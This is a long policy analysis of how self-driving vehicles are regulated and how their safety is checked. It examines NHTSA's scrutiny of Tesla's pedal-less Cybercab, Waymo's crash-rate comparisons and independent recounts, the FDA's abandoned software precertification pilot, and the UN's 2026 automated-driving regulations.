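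One request concerned the standard for car brakes, which states: "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision without a foot-operated brake, and asked it to explain in detail how the Cybercab complied. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, NHTSA also asked whether a person could drive the car with temporary controls attached, and whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify it. If so, Tesla would have to explain how it could remove them without breaking the law against disabling required safety equipment. There is no public evidence that Tesla certified the car this way.

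NHTSA also demanded any information indicating that the cars did not comply, including from tests that Tesla considered invalid, and an officer has to swear that nothing is missing. Tesla therefore cannot use the defence Boeing gave for its silence about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, which was that no rule required it to share the documents. NHTSA still depends on Tesla to search its own files honestly, but if the agency later finds a damaging test that Tesla left out, it will not have to argue about whether Tesla should have volunteered it.

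### What Tesla seems to be arguing

Tesla has not published its reasoning. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), its position is that the Cybercab already complies and so needs no exemption. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) describes the position slightly differently, as a claim that federal rules on manual controls do not cover the car. Both descriptions could be right, because the law requires a car to meet only the *applicable* standards. If a rule written for human drivers does not apply to a car that nobody drives, the car can lack a brake pedal and still comply. Lambert expects this argument to be the core of Tesla's defence.

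The argument is reasonable on safety grounds. A foot brake does little good in a car with no driver, and NHTSA has begun changing the standard so that cars driven only by software will not need one, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

Legally, the argument looks weaker. If the pedal requirement already did not apply to such cars, NHTSA would have little reason to remove it for them, and Zoox would not have needed an exemption from the brake standard. When NHTSA announced the query, it also said that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes rewriting them. A court might still side with Tesla, but the company's argument better supports changing the rule than ignoring it.

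Tesla had a strong commercial reason to conclude that the Cybercab complied. Axios reports that Elon Musk's plans depend on making Cybercabs by the millions. NHTSA allowed Zoox 2,500 vehicles a year, and at that rate Tesla would need 400 years to make a million. Boeing faced a similar temptation over MCAS, although Tesla's decision was much easier for outsiders to notice.

The competence argument barely applies to this dispute, because anyone can see that the Cybercab has no brake pedal, and Tesla's engineers have no special authority on whether the law requires one.

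### Secrecy from the public and from the regulator

Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer the special order. NHTSA gave it until 30 October, and Tesla responded. The public version of its response is one sentence, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026): "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA had announced no finding by early December.

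Tesla's response is secret from the public, but NHTSA can read it, compare it with the cars and reject it. This differs from the Cruise case, in which the company left the dragging out of its reports to the regulator. Companies can legally request such secrecy. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), from a separate audit query, Tesla relied on an exemption in the freedom of information law and asked NHTSA to protect the material it had marked as confidential.

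Withholding Tesla's argument from the public makes it harder to check the regulator. The FAA accepted poor answers from Boeing about pilot training, and outsiders learned how poor they were only after two crashes. If NHTSA accepts a weak argument from Tesla, nobody outside the two organisations will be able to point that out. Some of Tesla's test data may well deserve protection, but the case for protecting its reading of the brake standard seems weaker, because a competitor could mainly use it to make the same argument.

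Zoox's files show that regulators and companies can keep real secrets without hiding everything. NHTSA blacked out some details in the demonstration letter, including the software version, but left most of the conditions readable. Zoox later filed an application with confidential appendices, but put an owner's manual and a guide for emergency crews in a public docket. Critics of the company could use this public material to challenge it.

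### Where self-certification works and where it doesn't

Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal way to put a car on the American market, not a shortcut Tesla invented. Self-certification suits ordinary cars rather well, so Lambert is too harsh in calling it "the whole problem". Where a standard sets a precise test, the manufacturer can run it, NHTSA can repeat it, and both should get about the same result. The agency can then concentrate on the few models that raise doubts.

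The industry can also fairly complain that asking for permission is slow. NHTSA has acknowledged that Part 555, which it designed for conventional vehicles, is poorly suited to processing applications for automated ones quickly. Four years passed between Zoox's certificate and its permission to charge passengers, though Zoox spent three of those years defending the certificate. A developer with a safe car loses money during such a delay, and if the car is safer than human drivers, people may also be injured or killed in crashes it would have prevented.

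But the advantages depend on a test that both sides accept. When a car is so unusual that its maker has to invent the tests or decide which standards to skip, the certificate records the maker's opinion on the points in dispute. A delay in checking the certificate also leaves the public exposed to any safety risk for longer. NHTSA produced its inspection report 21 months after opening the Zoox query. That delay mattered less with 64 cars than it would with Tesla's estimated 1,000, and Tesla hopes to make its first customer deliveries by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). If the Cybercab query takes as long, NHTSA may remove the pedal requirement before it decides whether Tesla violated it.

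Even a quick decision would settle only whether the Cybercab has the right equipment. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, for exceeding speed limits in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries, and the agency has not yet decided whether the allegation merits an investigation. It is considering the petition under its powers over safety defects, separately from the audit query. Zoox must report its cars' traffic citations every month as a condition of its exemption, but Tesla does not have to do this for the Cybercab because it has no exemption for that car.

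## Waymo: a safety claim backed by published crash data

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of paid robotaxis in the United States. Unlike Tesla, which marked its entire answer about the Cybercab as confidential, Waymo publishes how far its cars drive with no human driver, which crashes they are involved in, and how it calculates the human crash rate for comparison. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance. No other self-driving company has published evidence this strong of its own competence.

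### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo counts any crash in which someone inside or outside its car reports an injury, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact, because police statistics on human drivers leave them out too.

The human rate comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It also counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting human crashes per mile would make people look nearly twice as safe, relative to Waymo, as they are.

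Waymo then makes two adjustments. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo scales up the human rate to include them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

The resulting human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about 3.77 × 271.3 = 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in about 0.67 × 271.3 = 182, which is 841 fewer, or 82%.

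| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Human rate adjusted for unreported crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | No |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | No |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | No |

Waymo's lower injury rate doesn't depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag figures don't use it and show at least as large a reduction.

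The types of crash are also consistent with the cars driving well. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404, and in two that involved no other road user, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169, but a careful driver has less control over being hit from behind than over running into a wall.

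### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check Waymo's crash counts better than its mileage. NHTSA's standing general order, the federal rule under which Cruise filed its incomplete reports, covers crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of impact. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report within five days a crash in which anyone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is struck, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle is towed. The company must report most lesser crashes the following month. Late or untruthful reports carry the same maximum penalty that Tesla faced over the Cybercab order.

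Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counts, so a researcher can look the crash up in NHTSA's files and dispute how Waymo classified it. For the most serious injuries, Waymo uses police reports obtained through public records requests. Outsiders can also recalculate the crash rate for human drivers, because it is based on government data and Waymo publishes the mileage, broken down by small map area, that it uses to adjust for location.

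But Waymo writes the descriptions of its own crashes and can ask NHTSA to keep them confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that this lets companies hide potentially critical details.

The order also became narrower in June 2025. Waymo's website still says that the company must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order no longer requires a report if, for example, another car bumps a Waymo and causes less than $1,000 of damage and a sore neck that needs no trip to hospital. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials, warned in AAMVA (2026) that this could hide cases in which a car failed to detect an approaching vehicle. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives an earlier total of 170.7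 million miles through December 2025, which suggests that more than a third of Waymo's miles came after the change. The gap in reporting probably has little effect on the overall comparison, because companies must still report every airbag deployment.

Waymo's mileage figures come from the company itself, but it would have had to overstate them more than fivefold to turn a human injury rate into the one it reports. An exaggeration that large would be hard to hide from investors, insurers and state officials. The larger problem is that no federal rule requires companies to disclose mileage, so a company with a poor crash rate can withhold it. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or none.

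Waymo says that an independent third party audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff give a car extra information in unusual situations, and found that it follows industry best practice. That is useful evidence, but only about one part of the operation. Waymo relies on its own approval guidelines and safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for the road.

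### Papers, insurance claims and an outside recount

Waymo published its method in three peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo set out the benchmarks for human drivers in 2024. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used them to assess Waymo's cars in a 2024 paper covering 7.1 million miles and a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million. Peer reviewers can find errors in the method, but they do not audit a company's mileage logs or crash reports.

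Insurance claims provide a different test of Waymo's safety, because drivers whose cars are damaged by a Waymo have a financial reason to file a claim regardless of what Waymo reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety features. The study was not independent of Waymo, since four of its six authors had also written the company's crash papers.

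The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor ones from the self-driving total, rather than adding missing ones to the human total. They read company descriptions of 736 crashes between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved Waymos with no driver. Across 50 million miles, Waymo's rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

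The institute found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

San Francisco shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Waymo puts the human injury rate there at 6.71 per million miles and its own rate 90% lower. Teoh and colleagues used drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, and got a human rate of 1.27. The two figures cover different years, and Waymo's includes unreported crashes, but most of the gap seems to come from Waymo's focus on the dense streets where its cars work. Although that focus is reasonable, Waymo's current injury rate of 0.67 would be only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure. Waymo's rate is lower than either benchmark, but how much lower depends heavily on an adjustment that few readers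 of its website could assess.

The institute paid for this study itself, and Waymo could not overrule its findings. Two of its researchers had earlier helped Waymo researchers write a checklist for such studies, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness, so these were friendly reviewers. Even so, the institute's president, David Harkey, criticised the available data, saying in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

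One weakness of the recount is that it relies on descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify federal crash reports from all operators. In 512 of the reports, a field on the form named a police agency, but the written descriptions in at least 237 of those did not mention the police. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have judged some crashes too minor to count as reportable when they were not. If they missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its true rate would be 2.56, still 37% below the human rate.

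Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Of the 64 driverless Waymos in the institute's count, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone gets hurt. Waymo has a good reply. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag figures have fallen just as far.

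Crash rates can also count against a developer. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using mileage the companies reported to California's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark and Cruise's was well above it. The paper came out in March 2024, five months after California suspended Cruise's permits for other reasons.

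Another criticism is that human drivers set a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the bar "way too low" in its headline on the institute's study. Teoh and colleagues wrote that a lower crash rate than humans "does not mean" a fleet is safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The average is the right benchmark for deciding whether Waymo would reduce a city's injuries, but a passenger cannot use it to judge whether a Waymo is safer than a good taxi driver.

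### What the averages missed

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) notes. The Austin school district found violations on its bus cameras, and kept finding them after Waymo updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. These violations would not have shown up in the crash rate. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds distance but no crash to Waymo's record, which very slightly lowers the rate.

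Delays to emergency crews are just as hard to see in crash data. According to a repost of a Verge article, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and such events rarely appear in the federal data. A delay like that could lead to a death without anyone recording a crash. In July the Department of Transportation told developers to fix the problem, calling a vehicle that cannot deal safely with emergency crews "a danger to the general public" (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, pointed out that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency to move the cars.

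Waymo's most serious problems were on freeways. Earlier in 2026, it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway rides after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. After it resumed the rides, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On Highway 280, a motorist filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

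On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, for both its commercial service and its driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite Waymo's earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the events on Highway 101 had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with officials to resume service. It also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

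Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the freeway ban does not contradict its safety figures. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Someone who read only the headline figure of 82% could easily have assumed it applied to every road the cars used.

These episodes count against Waymo's competence at fixing faults. With both school buses and construction zones, the company knew about the fault, changed its software and then saw the cars do much the same thing again. A low crash rate is poor evidence that a developer can find and fix faults that seldom cause crashes.

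People noticed these problems without needing access to Waymo's software. A school district had cameras on its buses, ambulance crews could see what was in their way, and a motorist had a phone. NHTSA could collect such cases systematically, but in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) it declined to require reports of near misses because of the burden on industry. It described its standing order as an "early-warning mechanism" that is not designed for comparing crash rates. The agency's planned standards for automated driving should include tests of how the cars behave, and Morrison hopes to finish them before the end of President Trump's term.

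### How much prior review the data can replace

Where Waymo already operates, its record is better evidence of safety than any advance review could have produced. No inspector reading design documents in 2020 could have shown that the cars would injure far fewer people than human drivers. Requiring Waymo to prove this again before it adds cars in Phoenix would cause delay for little benefit.

But this evidence did not exist when the cars were first allowed onto the road. For 2021, the institute's data contain one reportable Waymo crash in 328,000 driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.4 over that distance, so the result was consistent with Waymo's cars being much safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. Waymo had to put its cars on public roads to find out, and for that decision the public depended on Waymo's own judgement and whatever state officials had checked.

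Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it still has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison with human drivers. At the rate in the institute's data, human drivers would be involved in only about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

Waymo faces a milder form of the same difficulty whenever it changes something important. Its published crash rate combines every version of the software because each version has too few miles to be assessed separately. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in new places. After years of driving well on city streets, the cars were still unprepared for a closed lane on Highway 101, and freeway crash data would have been available only after crashes had happened. A reviewer could instead have put cones, signs and a patrol car on a test track, watched what a Waymo did, and repeated the test after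 each fix. This kind of outside review would take days and would be most useful before Waymo moves onto a new type of road.

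## Rules that examine the company: the FDA software pilot and the UN driverless-vehicle regulation

Waymo can support its safety claims with 271 million driverless miles. A company launching something new has no such record, so a regulator deciding whether to trust it has to examine the company itself, much as Bryant Walker Smith proposed. Officials have tried at least twice to turn that idea into a procedure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent five years exploring whether well-run software companies could get a lighter review of their products, then dropped the plan. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles that call for examining both the manufacturer and the vehicle.

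### Precertifying the company

When software diagnoses or treats a disease, the FDA regulates it as a medical device, even if it runs on an ordinary phone. The legal framework dates from 1976 and suits a pacemaker better than an app whose maker releases a new version every few weeks. In July 2017 the agency launched its Software Precertification pilot to test whether it could examine a developer's organisation thoroughly and then examine each of its products less closely.

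Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA explained in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that it stopped at nine because American agencies need permission from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

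Under the plan, the FDA would assess the company, then decide whether a particular product needed review before sale. Any review would be streamlined, and the company would then monitor how the product performed in use, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* This is a moderate form of the competence argument, because the company would have to demonstrate its competence before getting the benefit.

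The appraisal was based on five principles: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. Nobody can measure a proactive culture directly, so FDA staff looked for figures that good companies already tracked. They questioned engineers, clinical staff, customer-service teams and human resources departments. From the answers, a workshop, public comments and published research, they collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted the common ones into nine groups. The groups included complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks", in which a company withdraws an update and restores the previous version.

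The pilot's most useful result may be the agency's finding that such figures, tracked over time, were more informative than a company's written procedures alone. For example, a procedure may require staff to investigate every complaint, but only the figures show how many complaints have waited a year.

FDA staff also saw that companies differed in maturity. Some could show that they followed their own procedures, while more mature ones could point to specific occasions when their data had led them to improve a process or product. Boeing would have rated poorly on this scale for its handling of MCAS, because it recorded its test pilot's slow response but did not change the design.

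But the pilot did not test whether companies that rated well on its scale made safer software. The FDA assumed that good processes, applied rigorously, produce safe and effective software. To check this, it would have had to appraise good and bad companies and see whether the good ones later had fewer recalls or injured fewer patients, but it had only nine volunteers and very few products. Indicators can also mislead. A company with few recorded complaints may have an excellent product, or it may not be answering its complaints line, and a company that knows the FDA counts rollbacks has a reason to avoid making them.

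### Trial runs beside the normal review

The FDA first tested the idea on software it had already reviewed. Its staff considered whether an account of the company's appraisal could replace some of the usual paperwork. In July 2019 the agency said that these tests supported the streamlined review, according to *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019).

According to the final report, reviewers could use either a bare statement that the company had passed, provided nobody expected them to look further, or a full account of the appraisal. A mid-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. An appraisal therefore saves a reviewer much work only if the reviewer accepts the result without asking how colleagues reached it.

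For new products, the FDA planned a better test. A company would send its software through the normal review while the agency assembled a mock package from the appraisal and the streamlined review. Staff could see whether both routes led to the same decision. Only the normal review would determine whether the product went on sale, so a mistake in the mock review could not hurt a patient. This was a stronger design than the alternating weeks that the FAA later used at Boeing, because both reviews would cover the same product.

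But the trial produced little. The FDA limited it to the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no approved equivalent, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. The final report does not say how often the mock and normal reviews agreed.

### Why the FDA stopped

In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA to ask about its legal authority for the programme and how it would protect patients. The legal doubt turned out to be well founded. A De Novo decision approves one product and also sets the conditions for any later product that is substantially equivalent, whoever makes it. If the FDA had set conditions that made sense only for an appraised company, unappraised companies would have inherited them. *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority* (McCarty,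 2022) describes this as an inability to wall off the pilot's results from other applications.

The FDA also could not require participants to hand over anything beyond what existing law required. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms the agency struggled to combine. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the scheme was "not practical to implement" under its current powers and said a new approach would need legislation.

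The FDA caused some of the difficulty itself. It carried out the first appraisals without setting criteria in advance, because it did not want to settle the design too early, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. That is a reasonable way to begin a pilot, but one might have hoped for more after five years. The FAA also lacked preset criteria when it nearly returned Boeing's inspection powers in 2023, though the FDA at least reported the problem in its own program.

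Software engineer Derek Jones (2022) called the final report a discussion document "free of any 'key findings'" in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a mailing-list post whose title names the wrong agency. That is fair comment on the numbers, but the report contains one finding that matters a lot for the competence argument. The FDA decided that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also could not identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

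New legislation would not remove that problem. A company can write tidy, well-tested code that performs a medically useless calculation, and its defect statistics will not show this. The appraisal could spare a company from describing the same development process in every application. That would be a real saving, but much smaller than the one the pilot was meant to find.

Monitoring after sale was meant to make up for the lighter review beforehand. In a 2020 update, however, the FDA said more testing was needed to understand how health benefits might appear in data from real use. If the data cannot show whether patients benefit, an early mistake about a product's effectiveness may go uncorrected for a long time.

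### One set of requirements in two UN texts

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that countries apply under one of two treaties. On 24 June 2026 it adopted a version of its automated-driving rules for each treaty. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement based on type approval, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, or GTR 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with self-certification, such as the United States. The two texts have largely the same requirements.

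The earliest likely date for Regulation 185 to enter into force is the end of January 2027. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent its member countries a formal notice giving them six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

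GTR 26 is not directly binding. A country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for putting some or all of it into national law, and must explain why in writing if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. China is further along. Its representative told a UN meeting in January that China's national rules build on the draft and add more detail, according to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

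Both texts require an automated driving system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars, but the rules do not quantify it. Under guidance proposed by officials and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it determines what such a driver would do, and assessors should not presume that any one method is better. The manufacturer therefore proposes part of the standard it must meet, and the assessor needs enough expertise to recognise when that standard is too low.

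### What the manufacturer has to show

The rules contain few fixed tests. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

The safety management system must cover the company's suppliers, and people inside and outside the company must audit it periodically. Uber's self-driving division had no such system in 2017, and an auditor would have discovered this quickly.

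The safety case covers the particular system. The manufacturer makes claims about it, supports each claim with an argument, and supports the argument with evidence. For example, it might claim that its car avoids people who cross a road between junctions. The argument could be that the car recognises such people from further away than it needs to stop, and the evidence could be measurements of both distances in daylight, darkness and rain. An assessor can challenge the evidence by asking whether anyone in the tests was pushing a bicycle, or challenge the argument by asking what happens if the software keeps changing its classification of an object. The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the system may drive, such as types of road, speeds and weather, and provide evidence that covers them.

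Much of that evidence will come from simulation, because no company can meet every rare situation on real roads. But simulated pedestrians do only what programmers thought of, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible and to understand their limits. The January draft even covered the qualifications of the people who run the software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that assessors should judge a simulator by its results instead of its operators' qualifications. That seems right where results are available to compare. If a simulator predicted that a car would stop two metres short of a dummy, and the car hit it on the track, the simulator was wrong regardless of the engineers' qualifications. For situations too dangerous or rare to stage, there may be nothing to compare, and the assessor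 has to ask who made the modelling choices and whether they were competent to make them.

Manufacturers must also test on tracks and on real roads. Assessors can then run confirmatory tests, although the January draft let each country choose whether to run them. The carmakers complained that the draft did not define the test scenarios precisely. They have a reason to want certainty, but a company can't tune its software to scenarios it doesn't know.

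After the vehicles go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and revise its assessment of the risks. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related data, readable in a standard format through an electronic interface. These requirements concern candour more than skill, and similar ones would have helped the officials investigating Cruise.

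The carmakers think the reporting requirement is too broad. They pointed out that an injury counts if the person needs "medical attention", which could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. The European Commission, by contrast, wants to make more use of near misses. It tested several warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which means it would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This suggests that regulators could learn from near misses before anyone is hurt, though it does not show that near misses can predict which fleet will have more crashes.

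### Who checks, and what happens after a failure

Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority audits the manufacturer's management system and assesses the safety case and test facilities, usually with the help of a technical service, a testing organisation that the authority appoints. They may also run tests. If the authority is not satisfied, it can refuse approval, and the manufacturer then can't sell the vehicle where approval is compulsory. Some countries will add their own rules. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and regulating vehicles in use (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*).

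Under guidance proposed in the summer of 2026 and summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a failed test leads to a retest by the manufacturer rather than immediate refusal. The assessor first gives the manufacturer its results. If the retest agrees with them, the manufacturer develops a remedy and sends evidence that it works. If the results differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

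Repeating a test that gives a surprising result is good practice, since the assessor may have set it up badly. But automated driving software may fail only some of the time. If a car mishandles a situation in one run out of ten and the assessor happens to see it, the manufacturer could repeat the test five times and have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing wrong. Both sides would be reporting honestly, and the car would still have the fault. The assessor should therefore treat the first failure as real until someone explains it.

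Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer can seek approval from one country and use it in others, so the least capable authority could admit a car to many markets. The drafters evidently considered this, because the regulation includes requirements for the authorities' own competence. When Switzerland asked in January whether these requirements also applied to countries that only receive an approval, Britain replied that they applied only to the country granting it. A receiving country may therefore have nobody able to judge whether the approval was a good one.

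The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that no jurisdiction yet had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft. The carmakers it represents have an interest in saying so, and training assessors is one remedy, but the FAA's experience with MCAS suggests that the worry is justified.

GTR 26 does not require any country to set up an approval authority. The carmakers said that the draft's review before deployment amounted to type approval, and that NHTSA had neither the legal power nor the staff to carry it out. They wanted the agency to examine documents and audit companies instead, and to concentrate on vehicles already on the road. NHTSA could then read a proper safety case, which would give it far more information than a voluntary self-assessment does. But it would lose the chance to stop a bad design before anyone rides in it, as happened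 with Tesla's Cybercab.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who decides before sale |
|---|---|---|
| FDA pilot, as planned | The company, then less of the product | The FDA |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The company and the product | A national approval authority |
| GTR 26 in a country with self-certification | The company and the product | The manufacturer, unless national law says otherwise |
| NHTSA's planned driving standards | How the vehicle drives | The manufacturer, subject to later checks by NHTSA |

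The FDA would have let a good appraisal of the company replace part of the product review. The UN rules require every manufacturer to pass an audit of its management system and to produce a safety case for each driving system, and excellence in one doesn't excuse it from the other. This takes more work, but regulators don't have to decide how much of the product review a good company can skip, a problem the FDA could not solve.

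### NHTSA's driving tests

NHTSA, by contrast, is planning federal standards for how an automated vehicle drives. American law pushes it toward this approach. A federal vehicle standard must be objective and concern the vehicle's performance, so a requirement that the company have a good safety culture would not qualify.

Such tests are hard to write. In January 2025 NHTSA acknowledged that the necessary "data, methods, and metrics" did not yet exist. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quoted that passage back to the agency a year later. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it invited comments, due by 31 July 2027, on possible chapters covering topics that include safety management systems, safety cases, work zones and emergency crews. If this continues, American developers will face compulsory tests of the car, while guidance about the company will remain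 voluntary.

A driving test has a major advantage over an audit because a car can fail it however good the company's documents are. But someone has to think of each hazard in advance, including ones like the closed lanes that Waymo had trouble with, and every developer can practise for a published test. In a good safety case, the company must explain how it looked for situations that no test covers, so the UN approach and NHTSA's would work better together than either would alone.

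### Marks for paperwork

Auditing a company's procedures can reward the company that writes the best procedures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised this objection with NHTSA, arguing that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of the people involved, which a third party does not make less subjective. It said extensive documentation could also slow improvements, because engineers would have to update the documents whenever they changed the software.

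Boeing had written rules for safe design and still made MCAS depend on one sensor. The UN rules also have gaps. In September 2026 Britain circulated a list of requirements in Regulation 185 that no assessment provision covers, and of assessment provisions that match no requirement. A company could write a document to satisfy one of the uncovered requirements, and no one would be clearly responsible for checking whether it was true.

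The carmakers want objective performance tests instead of process rules, but they also say that nobody yet knows how to measure a competent and careful driver. Until somebody does, dropping the process rules would leave regulators with little to check before a car goes on sale. The carmakers' other proposal, to keep the safety case as a documentation requirement, would help more.

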